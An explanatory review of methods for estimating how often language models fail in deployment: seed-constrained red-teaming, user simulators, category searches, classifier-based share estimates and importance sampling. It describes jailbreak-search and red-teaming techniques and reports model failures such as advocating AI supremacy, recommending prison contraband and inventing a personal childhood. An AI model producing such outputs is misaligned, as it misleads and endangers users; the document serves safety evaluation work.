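A failing tuple of 30 bits is weak evidence of failures in deployment, even for a large service. At one failure in 107 billion uses, a service with 100 million uses a day would have a failure about every three years. The bound holds for every length at once, so the red team can keep looking for shorter failing tuples and report the shortest without choosing a limit on length in advance.

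In a code Roger sketches, testers write the seeds and gaps in binary, put a 2 between them, and read the result as a number in base 3. For example, the tuple (5, 3, 2) means seed 5 for three tokens and then seed 2 for the rest. In binary, these numbers are 101, 11 and 10, so the tuple becomes 101211210, which is 7,905 when read in base 3. At most 7,906 tuples have a number of 7,905 or lower, so finding a failure among them is about as strong evidence as finding one among 7,906 plain seeds.

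Any valid code gives a true bound, but an inefficient one can make the bound much weaker, so getting the code right matters more than he thinks. Under his code, the single seed 1,000 has the number 29,430, which makes the bound about 29 times weaker than it needs to be, and the loss is greater for longer tuples.

### Paying only for what the search steers

Suppose a failure requires the user to mention being a nurse, and after the first hundred tokens of a certain message the simulator does this in one continuation out of 64. The red team keeps those hundred tokens and tries different seeds for the rest, succeeding after about 64 attempts. If the red team has agreed in advance to allow one switch, within the first 128 tokens and to one of 64 seeds, the tuple takes 13 bits to encode. Roger's more flexible code would use about 26 bits for the same switch, making the bound about 9,000 times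 weaker.

Both figures are tiny compared with the improbability of the text. If the message has 200 tokens and a perplexity of 20, its probability is about 2^−864. A likelihood limit counts the improbability of every word, including the ones the red team didn't care about, while the seed method counts only the places where the red team intervened. For example, leaving the milliseconds in a timestamp random adds nothing to the total, but requiring one particular value adds about 10 bits.

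The number of bits needed also reflects other wordings that would have worked. The user might write "I'm a nurse" or "I've just come off a night shift on the ward", and the search can use any seed that produces a suitable continuation. If suitable continuations have a combined probability of 1 in 64, finding one takes about 6 bits, however improbable each exact wording is. The length of a tuple can therefore give some information about r, because it depends on the size of the family of failing prompts.

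If the red team needs an exact string, the number of bits required to reproduce it approaches the full improbability of the text. A jailbreak that the simulator would write with probability 2^−300 takes about 300 bits, plus the bits needed for the gaps. Finding it gives the red team no useful information about ordinary use.

### Baselines and a contest

Roger suggests two baselines. One finds the tuples that reproduce existing attacks, to measure how heavily those attacks were selected. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a sequence of choices and mostly extends the beginnings that have worked best so far.

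Aviation researchers have searched over seeds in this way. In the aircraft tests described earlier, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues had only a compiled version of the collision-avoidance system, with its internal state hidden. Their search therefore gave the simulator a seed at each step instead of choosing the pilots' movements directly. It either drew a new seed or reused one that had scored well, with a bonus for seeds it had seldom tried. Once it left the explored part of the search tree, it simulated the rest of the flight with random seeds and used the result to update the scores along the path. Replaying the highest-scoring sequence of seeds reproduced the near-collision.

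*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) adapted this search to a system that can be evaluated only at the end of a run. A prompt search has the same difficulty, because the target model doesn't respond until the message is complete. The two aviation searches don't give the bound above, because they reward likely paths but don't penalize the choice of seeds. Under Roger's constraint, the algorithm would try low-numbered seeds first and incur a penalty for each switch.

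Automated searches may struggle to find typical failures even with such help. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested ways to sample a model's rare behaviours as they would naturally occur. Their tests used fixed prompts and a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, though they note that the problem could also cover a simulator's prompts together with the target's responses. Methods that use little compute, such as instructing the model to misbehave, produced failures that differed a lot from natural ones. In a search for swearing in answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", the natural cases mostly explained the phrase and happened to include a swear word, while altering the model's internal activations produced garbled strings.

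Training on genuine failures gave more faithful samples, but it took about a million model runs to match the methods that use less compute. If prompts are similar, an algorithm may search for the wrong kind of failure and miss the ones in the seed set. This is another reason not to conclude much from a search that finds no failures.

Roger expects people to do far better than language models at this. He is most interested in a contest to find the least cherry-picked input that causes bad behaviour. The targets could include harmful explanations, security flaws that the model doesn't point out, and text that hijacks another model. The failure would have to appear within a set number of tokens, so that nobody could win by making the model keep writing until something went wrong.

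The bound suits a contest because it covers the whole permitted set, so a thousand contestants searching the same tuples have no better chance of a false alarm than one perfect searcher. If the contest has several targets, r becomes the rate at which any of them occurs. The organisers should combine every seed with a random number they draw after publishing the simulator, so that nobody can choose a convenient generator.

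### Conversations and repeatable sampling

The method extends to conversations, where the simulator writes the user's turns, the target model writes its own, and the red team can switch seeds in any user turn. The bound applies to the failure rate per conversation. For an agent, the simulator also has to produce the tool results. Unlike a finished transcript, a seed tuple would record each choice the red team made.

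Roger thinks the main difficulty is training the simulator, because it has to respond to whatever the target model does. The same tuple will produce a different conversation with a different target model, so testers who want to retest a failure on the next version have to decide whether to replay the seeds or the text of the original conversation.

The scheme also requires a seed to give the same text every time, which ordinary language-model software doesn't guarantee. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get a different response when the server is busier, even if the model always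 picks the most probable token. Making the order of additions independent of batch size solves the problem.

Open software now supports repeatable sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of SGLang with deterministic sampling and a separate seed for each request. Switching seeds partway through a message is less standard, and Roger suspects that it will be hard to do efficiently, though he would accept a slow version at first. Without repeatable sampling, testers should save the first text that each tuple produces, because a red team could otherwise get extra attempts by rerunning a tuple until the text changed.

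### Simulator error in the tails

The bound applies to the failure rate on the simulator's messages. If the simulator writes failing messages c times as often as real users do, the bound on the chance of finding a failure becomes m · c · r, where m is the number of seeds and r is the real rate. With 10,000 seeds and a real rate of one in a million, a c of 100 raises the bound from 1 per cent to 100 per cent, so if a failure is found, the bound no longer gives a reason to think the real rate is higher than one in a million.

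A simulator can be excellent on average and still make errors this large on rare messages. Suppose it produces garbled text once in 10,000 messages and the target model always fails on garbled text. A sample of 10,000 seeds would contain a failure almost two times in three, even if no real user ever caused one. A realism test on 1,000 messages would include no garbled text about 90 per cent of the time. Testers can discard a message that is obviously garbled, but they will have more trouble with a plausible request that the simulator writes too often. They could check how often similar messages appear in real logs, though very rare requests may appear too seldom for a reliable count.

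The estimate can also be too low. If the simulator never writes the kind of message that causes a failure, no seed will reveal it.

Current simulators differ from real users even in simple ways. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared several with the people in WildChat:

| Source of the user's messages | Turns per conversation | Words per turn | Words in the longest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
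| Real users | 4.3 | 113 | 252 |
| Model fine-tuned on real conversations | 3.6 | 86 | 137 |
| Model told to play a user in a given scenario | 8.6 | 68 | 146 |

The fine-tuned model's longest turns were little more than half as long as those of real users. It would therefore probably trigger failures that depend on someone pasting in a very long document less often than real users do. Google Research's *ConvApparel* describes other faults in models that play users, such as unusual patience and encyclopedic knowledge. A patient simulator would seldom show how the target model treats someone who is losing their temper.

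Fine-tuning on real messages seems the better starting point for Roger's method, but that depends on the data. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained user models on WildChat and found that a base model was a better starting point than an instruction-tuned one. It conditioned each simulated user on a short summary of what the user wanted. Under a seed constraint, the testers would have to draw those summaries at random too. If the red team could write them, it could choose the subject of the conversation, and the estimated failure rate would not account for that choice.

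WildChat covers a narrow range of dates and assistants, so *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) checks whether its results carry over to a second simulator, trained on conversations from a different period with different assistants. Red teams could do the same. If a failure is easy to reach with both simulators, that is less likely to be due to an error peculiar to one of them, though both may share the same gaps.

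*DIAL* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence from mental health support. Fine-tuning had made its simulator's vocabulary less varied. *DIAL* then repeatedly trained the simulator against a second model that tried to tell simulated messages from real ones, until the second model did little better than guess. This restored the variety, and the simulated failure rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But these failures were common enough to measure in real conversations, so the correlation doesn't show that the simulator is accurate for events that happen once in a million.

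### Randomness in the target model

The target model's responses are random too, and the red team must not be able to resample them without counting each attempt. Suppose the target fails once in a million responses on every input. If the red team may request 100 responses to each of 10,000 messages, it gets a million attempts and has a 63 per cent chance of finding a failure. A bound that counts only the 10,000 seeds would wrongly put that chance at 1 per cent at most.

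Testers can prevent this by letting each tuple determine the seed for the target's response, so that every message gets exactly one response. Alternatively, they can let the red team choose the target's seed and count that choice as part of the search. Choosing among 100 responses adds about 7 bits. Always taking the target's most probable token would also remove the randomness, but it would change what the testers measure, because an input that causes a failure in 1 per cent of normal responses might then never cause one.

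### Choosing the simulator afterwards

A red team that tries several simulators and reports only the one that produced a failure is making another choice that the seeds don't record. If it tries 20 simulators with the same failure rate, its chance of finding a failure can be up to 20 times higher, equivalent to about 4 extra bits. The problem is worse in practice because failure rates differ between simulators, and the red team will tend to report the simulator with the highest rate.

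*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026), the published work closest to Roger's method, shows how much the rates can differ. It also searches only over the randomness behind a fixed prompt generator. The generator converts 200 random numbers into 40 tokens using a small language model's token embeddings, and the resulting prompts aren't meant to resemble what users write. The paper estimates how often target models respond to these prompts at extreme length or repeat themselves endlessly.

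Changing the model behind the generator changed some estimates by almost two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5 per cent of prompts when the generator used Nemotron's own vocabulary, but on 0.9 per cent when it used that of Qwen3-0.6B. The estimated rate of endless repetition by Qwen3.8-27B was 5 per cent with one small Qwen model behind the generator and 0.09 per cent with another. Eshra and colleagues conclude that using the same generator for every model is useful for comparing them, but that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

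A simulator trained on real users should give less arbitrary results, but testers would still have to choose its training data, size and sampling settings. Even a common setting that drops the least probable tokens would exclude some rare user messages. Testers should therefore choose the simulator by how well it predicts real conversations it wasn't trained on, and keep it unchanged once the red team starts looking for failures.

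## Searching over kinds of query instead of single prompts

A red team that picks a simulator's seeds is still picking individual messages. In abstractive red-teaming, a method from Rahn and colleagues, the search picks only a description of a kind of query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A separate language model, which the search does not train, writes queries that fit the description. If many of these queries make the target model fail, the testers have found a family of failing inputs, and the number of failures in deployment depends on how many users send queries of that kind.

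### The models behind the search

Rahn and colleagues call such a description a category. It consists of attributes, which are sentences about a query's subject, tone, language or format. A category generator writes categories, and a query generator turns a category into a query that a user might send. A reward model scores how badly the target's response breaks a given rule, and a filter model scores how openly the query asks for bad behaviour.

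The two generators were trained on 1.4 million public queries, about 85 per cent of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes, which the team grouped into four categories containing one, two, three and four attributes. The team fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, to write the categories and another to write a query from a category.

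The team used only the first message of each conversation, so the method can't find failures that develop over several turns. They also removed exact duplicates and some repetitive traffic, so a prompt that a thousand people copied from a website counts once. The generators therefore learn which kinds of query exist more accurately than how common each kind is.

To train the reward model, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write responses of varying quality and GPT-4.1-Mini judge which of two was worse. The reward model learned to score responses so that one with score a is judged worse than one with score b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). A response that scores two points higher than another has an 88 per cent chance of being judged worse. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of zero does not separate good responses from bad ones.

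The filter gives the lowest possible reward to any query that asks too openly for bad behaviour. Without it, many of the categories the search found looked like jailbreak attempts. The testers set the threshold, so they can search for anything from hostile queries to completely innocent ones.

### The two search algorithms

Category-Level RL (CRL) uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator. Each round has four steps:

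1. The category generator writes 16 categories, in eight pairs.
2. The query generator writes 16 queries for each category, and the target model answers them.
3. The reward model scores the responses, and the highest score becomes the category's reward.
4. Within each pair, training makes the category with the higher reward more probable and the other less probable, in proportion to the difference.

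Rahn and colleagues judge finished categories by their mean score, but they found that rewarding the maximum score during training led to better mean scores. They left out the usual KL penalty because it made training unstable. The queries stay natural because the query generator is fixed, which prevents the search from settling on one strange string.

Query-Category Iteration (QCI) doesn't train any model during the search:

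1. The program draws 240 random categories, gets one query and response from each, and keeps the five that score highest.
2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads these five and writes five attributes that the queries share.
3. The program tries 240 more categories. It makes 200 of them from subsets of the five attributes, with 40 subsets of each size, and draws the other 40 at random.
4. It keeps the five highest-scoring queries from the old and new ones together, and returns to step 2.

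A QCI search converges quickly on a region that depends heavily on its starting queries, so the team ran 15 searches in parallel and reported the best category that any of them found.

### What the searches found

The rules came from 12 principles in an early version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. The principles include not being racist, not encouraging illegal activity, not advocating AI supremacy and not claiming to have a life history. The seven target models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4.1-Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all released in 2025 or earlier. The numerical comparison covers all 12 principles for Llama and four principles for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1-Mini, while the Claude models appear only in examples.

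The baseline draws categories at random from the untrained category generator and keeps the best, which Rahn and colleagues liken to simulating a deployment. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model. These are some of the mean scores of the best category for Llama, averaged over three runs without the filter:

| Principle violated | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
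| AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Abuse of the user | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every comparison. CRL ended with higher scores than QCI on 11 of the 12 principles for Llama, but QCI reached high scores with fewer queries, so it is the better choice when the number of queries is limited.

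The efficiency gain is a higher score for the same number of queries, which doesn't show that the search finds failures random sampling would miss. A sample of 102,400 random queries has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one example of a failure that occurs about once in 34,000 uses. A few isolated failures would hardly change any category's mean score, so the comparison doesn't reflect random sampling's ability to find them.

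A developer learns more from a category of failing queries than from a single failing prompt, because the category shows that the failure doesn't depend on one exact wording. With the filter on, a search for encouragement of illegal activity found that GPT-4.1-Mini responds badly to requests for essential prison survival items. These requests pass the filter because they don't ask for anything illegal. The query generator words them in various ways, and the model enthusiastically recommends shanks, lockpicks and homemade alcohol, with an occasional sensible suggestion such as "mental resilience". Rahn and colleagues say only that the model "commonly" recommends contraband, and they don't estimate how many users ask about surviving in prison.

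### Share times failure rate

A claim about frequency requires both of those missing numbers. Let s be the category's share of D, and let f be its failure rate, which is the average of p(x) over the inputs in the category, weighted by how often users send them. The category then contributes s · f to the deployment rate r, so r is at least s · f.

Suppose a category makes up 0.2 per cent of traffic and the target fails on 3 per cent of the queries in that category. The category then contributes 0.002 × 0.03, or 6 failures per 100,000 uses. A service with 100 million uses a day would have 6,000 such failures each day.

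This is a much stronger result than a KL limit gives. If an attacker writes a category's queries in the same proportions as users do, its divergence from D is −ln s, so a divergence of 10 nats means the category's share s is about 1 in 22,000. If half of those queries cause failures, r is at least 1 in 44,000, compared with 1 in 1.9 billion under the general KL limit.

Contributions from different categories can be added together only if the categories don't overlap. A Chinese query about family roles belongs to both "in Chinese" and "about family roles", so adding the two contributions would count its failures twice.

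How many failures a category produces depends on its traffic as well as its failure rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or weaken their independence. Software development made up about 40 per cent of use and carried minimal risk, while the high-risk subjects together had a smaller share. A subject with 40 per cent of traffic and one failure in 10,000 uses would produce as many failures as a subject with 1 per cent of traffic and one failure in 250.

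### How categories narrow under optimisation

Rahn and colleagues found that Llama was much more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy in response to questions about technological timelines if the query was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The numbers below are invented, but they show what happens to a category of this kind as the search adds attributes:

| Category | Share of D | Failure rate | Failures per 100,000 uses |
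|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a prediction about technology | 0.2% | 3% | 6 |
| … and is in Chinese | 0.02% | 12% | 2.4 |
| … and asks for a sequential list | 0.002% | 40% | 0.8 |
| … and asks for exactly ten items, one per decade | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.09 |

From the first row to the last, the failure rate rises thirtyfold while the contribution falls by a factor of 67. Adding an attribute can never increase the contribution, because every failure in the narrower category was already in the wider one. A search that rewards only bad responses will still rank the last row highest, even though fixing only that row would remove 1.5 per cent of the failures in the first.

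The real searches narrowed in the same way. Many of CRL's highest-scoring categories had many attributes, sometimes ten or more, and the queries written from them became more alike as training went on. In a search for abusive responses from GPT-4.1-Mini, CRL found a category that specified a hostile tone, Spanish profanity, red asterisks and a particular closing word. Queries in this category had a mean score of 9.1 and a minimum of 8.4. QCI, which is limited to five attributes, found requests for insults in the style of the message board 4chan. These had a mean score of only 3.4 and ranged from −3.7 to 8.7, but many more people could plausibly send a request of this kind.

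Removing attributes has the opposite effect. For a category about grey-market car businesses that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest felonies, scores fell steadily as the team removed attributes at random. Claude Sonnet 4 often reminisced about a childhood in China when users asked in Chinese for a short, casual essay on the Spring Festival. It did so less often as the team removed attributes until only the festival remained. These tests measured the change in failure rate, one of the two changes in the table above. Nobody has published the change in share for any of these categories.

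Testers could limit the narrowing by capping the number of attributes, as QCI does, but that number is a crude guide to a category's share of traffic. "The query mentions the Hanseatic League" is one attribute and very rare, while a category with three common attributes might cover a tenth of traffic. A better approach would be to set a minimum share, measured on a sample of real queries, and search for the category with the highest failure rate above that minimum. Maximising share times failure rate wouldn't work, because the best category would be "any query", for which the product is r.

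### Whether the failures are likely in deployment

Rahn and colleagues say their method finds failures "likely to occur at deployment", but they don't measure any category's share of real traffic. They argue that a category covers many possible queries, so new users will send some of them, and that failures will follow "if even a small fraction of deployment queries fall within the problematic category".

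For a large service, the fraction can be very small. One of the few failure rates in the paper is for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described migrants as a problem in 29.2 per cent of its answers to a category of queries about Paris. With 100 million queries a day, that category would produce an average of one failure a day if it made up one in 29 million queries. Questions about what to take to prison are very probably at least that common. This is less certain for the Paris category, whose queries must be in Russian, ask for the city's disadvantages, request honest information based on tourists' complaints, and specify a number of points.

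A category's breadth is therefore a decent reason to expect its failures to occur somewhere, but it gives little support for any particular rate. If one in 100,000 queries fell in the prison category and half of those led to failures, the category would contribute 5 failures per million queries. If its share were one in 100 million, it would contribute 5 per billion. The search results don't favour either share. The category generator doesn't help either, because its probability of writing a description isn't the share of queries that fit that description. One query fits thousands of descriptions, and the generator learned from only four descriptions.

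The reward scores also aren't failure rates. A mean of 3.4 could come from a category in which every response is mildly bad or from one that mixes severe failures with harmless answers. Scores for different principles aren't comparable, because each principle has its own reward model. To get f, testers have to define the failure as a yes-or-no question and count the responses that fail. Rahn and colleagues did this for the Paris and Spring Festival categories, using GPT-4.1-Mini as the judge and a new query for each response.

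The search scores each category on 16 queries, which is too few for this count. If the model failed on 10 per cent of queries in each of 6,400 categories, about 110 categories would show at least five failures in 16 queries by chance, and a search would keep those. Testers need a few hundred new queries from the chosen category.

A related tool, SURF, tests f better but has the same gap over s. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built it in *Chunky Post-Training* to find behaviour that a model has learned to apply in the wrong place. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. SURF draws attributes from a dataset used to train models, weighting each by the scores of the worst queries it has appeared in, and combines up to five into a new query. Because it draws them separately, it can combine features that no real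 query has together.

Murray and colleagues then took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways, and sampled 100 responses to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent and fell only slightly with rewording. This is good evidence that the failures don't depend on exact phrasing, but it doesn't show how many users send similar prompts. *CART* (2026), which describes another adaptive search, states this limit more explicitly, saying that its results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

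### Measuring a category's share in a sample of logs

A developer can measure s by drawing a random sample of logged queries and using a classifier to find the fraction that fit the category. Companies already do this for broad subjects. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Since even these broad subjects account for only about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 messages, a category with five specific attributes will often be far rarer.

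The share and the failure rate have to describe the same queries. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard 91 per cent of the time. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so it would be wrong to multiply the other 9 per cent by the 0.05 per cent share and get 4.5 failures per 100,000 messages.

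Classifier errors matter more as the category gets rarer. If the classifier recognises a share t of the queries that fit and wrongly accepts a share u of those that don't, the measured share is t · s + u · (1 − s). Solving for s gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model judges:

s = (measured share − u)/(t − u).

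If the true share is 0.2 per cent, t is 90 per cent and u is 0.1 per cent, the measured share would be 0.28 per cent. The contribution in the earlier example would then be 8.4 per 100,000 instead of 6, an error the correction would fix. If the true share were 0.001 per cent, with the same t and u, the measured share would be about a hundred times too high, and the correction would require knowing u to within a few parts in a million.

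*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest deals with this when it measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Pinterest tunes the classifier mainly to avoid false positives. It estimates the classifier's error rates on items drawn with the same random sampling scheme, because a convenient set of test cases can give misleading rates. It applies the correction once u reaches about a tenth of the measured share.

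For a very rare category, people or a stronger model can instead check every query the classifier accepts. If ten queries in a sample of a million (0.001 per cent) belong to the category, the classifier above would accept nine of them, along with about 1,000 that don't belong. One person could read all of these in a few days, and the estimate would then need correcting only for the queries the classifier missed.

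The classifier and the query generator also have to interpret the category the same way. One of Rahn and colleagues' categories describes advertisements that reflect the social attitudes of the early twentieth century, but two of the three queries they print for it ask about the 1950s. A classifier that applied the description literally would reject both, so s and f would refer to different queries. The query generator will write a query for any category it receives, even if no user has ever sent a query in that category. For CRL's longest categories, it has to follow ten or more attributes after training on at most four.

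Testers can avoid these mismatches by using the generated queries only for the search, then running the target model on the real queries that the classifier finds. A sample of a million logged queries would contain about 2,000 from a category with a 0.2 per cent share. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, one response to each would produce about 60 failures, enough to estimate the category's contribution to r to within about 13 per cent. Random sampling would need a million responses from the target model to find the same 60, so this method saves a lot of compute if the classifier takes much less to run than the target. Outside researchers can do the same with WildChat, to the extent that it resembles current traffic. Either way, the result is a lower limit on r, because it leaves out failures in every category the search didn't find.

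## Searching where failures are common and correcting for it

Importance sampling builds the correction into the search, whereas measuring a category's share of traffic corrects for the search after it has finished. Testers draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then discount each failure by how much more likely its input was in the search than in deployment. If the search made an input a thousand times more likely, a failure on that input counts as a thousandth of a failure. Testers can optimise the search for failures as strongly as they like, provided they can calculate how much this changed the probability of each input.

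### How the weights recover the rate

Statisticians call the distribution that testers draw from the proposal. Let Q(x) be the probability that the proposal produces input x. Multiplying and dividing by Q(x) doesn't change the deployment rate:

r = Σ D(x) · p(x) = Σ Q(x) · [D(x)/Q(x)] · p(x), summed over all inputs x.

The second sum is an average over inputs drawn from Q. Testers can therefore draw n inputs from Q, sample one response to each, and give each failure a weight of D(x)/Q(x). Adding up the weights and dividing by n gives an estimate of r. The estimate is right on average as long as Q can produce every input that can cause a failure.

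Suppose that each input either always fails or never does, and that failing inputs make up one in a million under D but half of what the proposal produces. Suppose also that the proposal makes every failing input 500,000 times more probable. Each failure then has a weight of 1/500,000. In 1,000 draws from the proposal, the testers see about 500 failures, whose weights add up to 0.001. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true rate of one in a million. The number of failures typically varies by about 16, so the estimate is typically off by about 3 per cent. Random sampling from D would need a billion draws for the same precision.

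A perfect proposal would be D restricted to the failing inputs, the same distribution that makes the KL limit exact. It would produce only failing inputs, in the same proportions as in deployment, so every weight would equal r and a single draw would give r exactly. Testers can't specify this distribution directly, because calculating its probabilities requires knowing r.

### A precise estimate can still be half the truth

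Now suppose that half of the failing inputs are questions about drug doses and half are requests in Finnish. The proposal still produces a failing input half the time, but it produces a failing Finnish request only once in a million draws. The failing drug questions make up half a millionth of D and half of Q, so each has a weight of one in a million. With 500 failures in 1,000 draws, the estimate is one in two million, which is half the true rate. The testers would again calculate a typical error of 3 per cent, because their sample gives no sign that failing Finnish requests are missing.

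The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct. A failing Finnish request makes up half a millionth of D and a millionth of Q, so its weight is one half. About one run in 1,000 will include such a request, and that run's estimate will be about 500 times too high. The other runs will give estimates of about half the true rate. Testers who do a single run will therefore almost certainly report a rate that is too low.

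Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They study responses instead of inputs, but their formula for the error applies to both. If h is the share of draws that fail, the square of the typical error, as a fraction of r, is

[(1 − h)/h + C/h]/n,

where C measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different failures. With perfectly even amplification C is zero, and 1,000 draws with h at one half give the 3 per cent error of the first example. With the missing Finnish requests, C is about 125,000 and the typical error is about 16 times r. Red teams normally try to raise h. They can easily make C far worse in doing so, because the quickest way to get more failures is to repeat the easiest ones.

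Testers usually check for uneven weights with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It gives the number of equally weighted failures that would carry as much information. If 500 failures all have the same weight, the effective sample size is 500. If one has 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size drops to about 34.

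This check can only use the weights in the sample. In the Finnish example, nearly every run has an effective sample size of about 500, the highest possible for that many failures. The problem would show up only in the rare run that includes a Finnish request, where the effective sample size would be about 1. Yang and colleagues warn that failures missing from the sample can make C arbitrarily large while the measured effective sample size stays high. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that the proposal covers all the failures, though a low one is a good reason to distrust the estimate.

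Even a poor proposal gives a lower limit on r. The weights are never negative and the estimate averages at most r, so the chance that the estimate is 20 or more times r is at most one in 20 (Markov's inequality). Testers who fix the proposal before drawing the final sample can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that r is at least a twentieth of their estimate. In the Finnish example, that limit is usually one in 40 million. The estimate gives no similar upper limit, because the proposal could miss any number of failures.

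### Rare inputs and rare responses

A failure can be rare because few users send an input that causes it, or because the target model seldom responds badly to an input that many users send. Importance sampling can correct for both. Let m(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives response y to input x, and q(y | x) the probability that a second, worse-behaved model does. If testers draw the input from Q and the response from the second model, each failure has a weight of

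[D(x)/Q(x)] · [m(y | x)/q(y | x)].

The propensity bound uses the same second ratio, but it averages the logarithms of the weights and so gives only a lower limit on ln p(x). Averaging the weights themselves gives an estimate of p(x).

Testing each input only once can miss the second kind of rarity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open chat models. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them when it always chose its most probable next token. When the team sampled 10,000 responses to each request, the model responded harmfully at least once to 74 per cent of the requests.

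A method that handles only one kind of rarity can estimate r accurately only in special cases. For example, testers could take a few prompts from their logs, estimate p(x) for each, and average the results. They wouldn't need to calculate D(x), because the logged prompts already come from D. This works if the target model is equally unlikely to fail on every input, but if all the failures come from a few rare inputs, the estimate of r would almost certainly be zero.

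Real models seem to be somewhere in between. The same paper used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. For the most harmful rewording, it was 19 per cent. If the other 24 rewordings were as safe as the original, the average over all 25 would be 0.8 per cent, about 8,000 times the original's rate. So even a precise estimate of p(x) for one wording can be a poor guide to r.

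### Estimating how often random inputs fail

Most work on rare inputs follows a test from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The test uses three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial input distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Each token is independent, so D(x) is a product of known frequencies. The task is to estimate the probability that the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token.

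To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method enough compute for only 65,536 runs. With that budget, random sampling would nearly always find nothing.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. The first calculates how much each token at each position raises the target token's score on average, then samples the tokens that raise it more frequently. It treats positions separately, so it can miss tokens that raise the score only in combination. The second takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to D(x) times a factor that grows with the target token's score. The importance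 weight D(x)/Q(x) therefore depends only on the score and a constant.

The random walk is adapted from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a well-known algorithm for finding jailbreaks. The original algorithm can only prove that a failing input exists. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can be converted into an estimator in this way, as long as someone can compute the ratios.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary random inputs, record its internal activations or output scores, and extrapolate to the rare event without searching for a failing input. The better of the two splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns a thousand runs into a million artificial activations, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between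 the target token's score and the highest score.

Both importance sampling methods beat both kinds of extrapolation, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. Treating positions separately worked better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

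They remain interested in extrapolation because it could work where any search would fail. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the hash as a random number.

### Multilevel splitting and the cost of being wrong

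The ranking of these methods depends partly on how their errors are scored. Wu and Hilton's penalty is r/e − ln(r/e) − 1, where r is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

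In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They propose another penalty, which stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

They also introduce a method based on multilevel splitting, which turns one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a score measures how close a sample is to failing. Testers start with 1,000 random samples, keep the top tenth, and copy those until they have 1,000 again. They then change each copy at random without letting its score fall below the cut-off for that top tenth, and repeat the process with a higher cut-off. If each round keeps a tenth and the samples reach failure after six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million.

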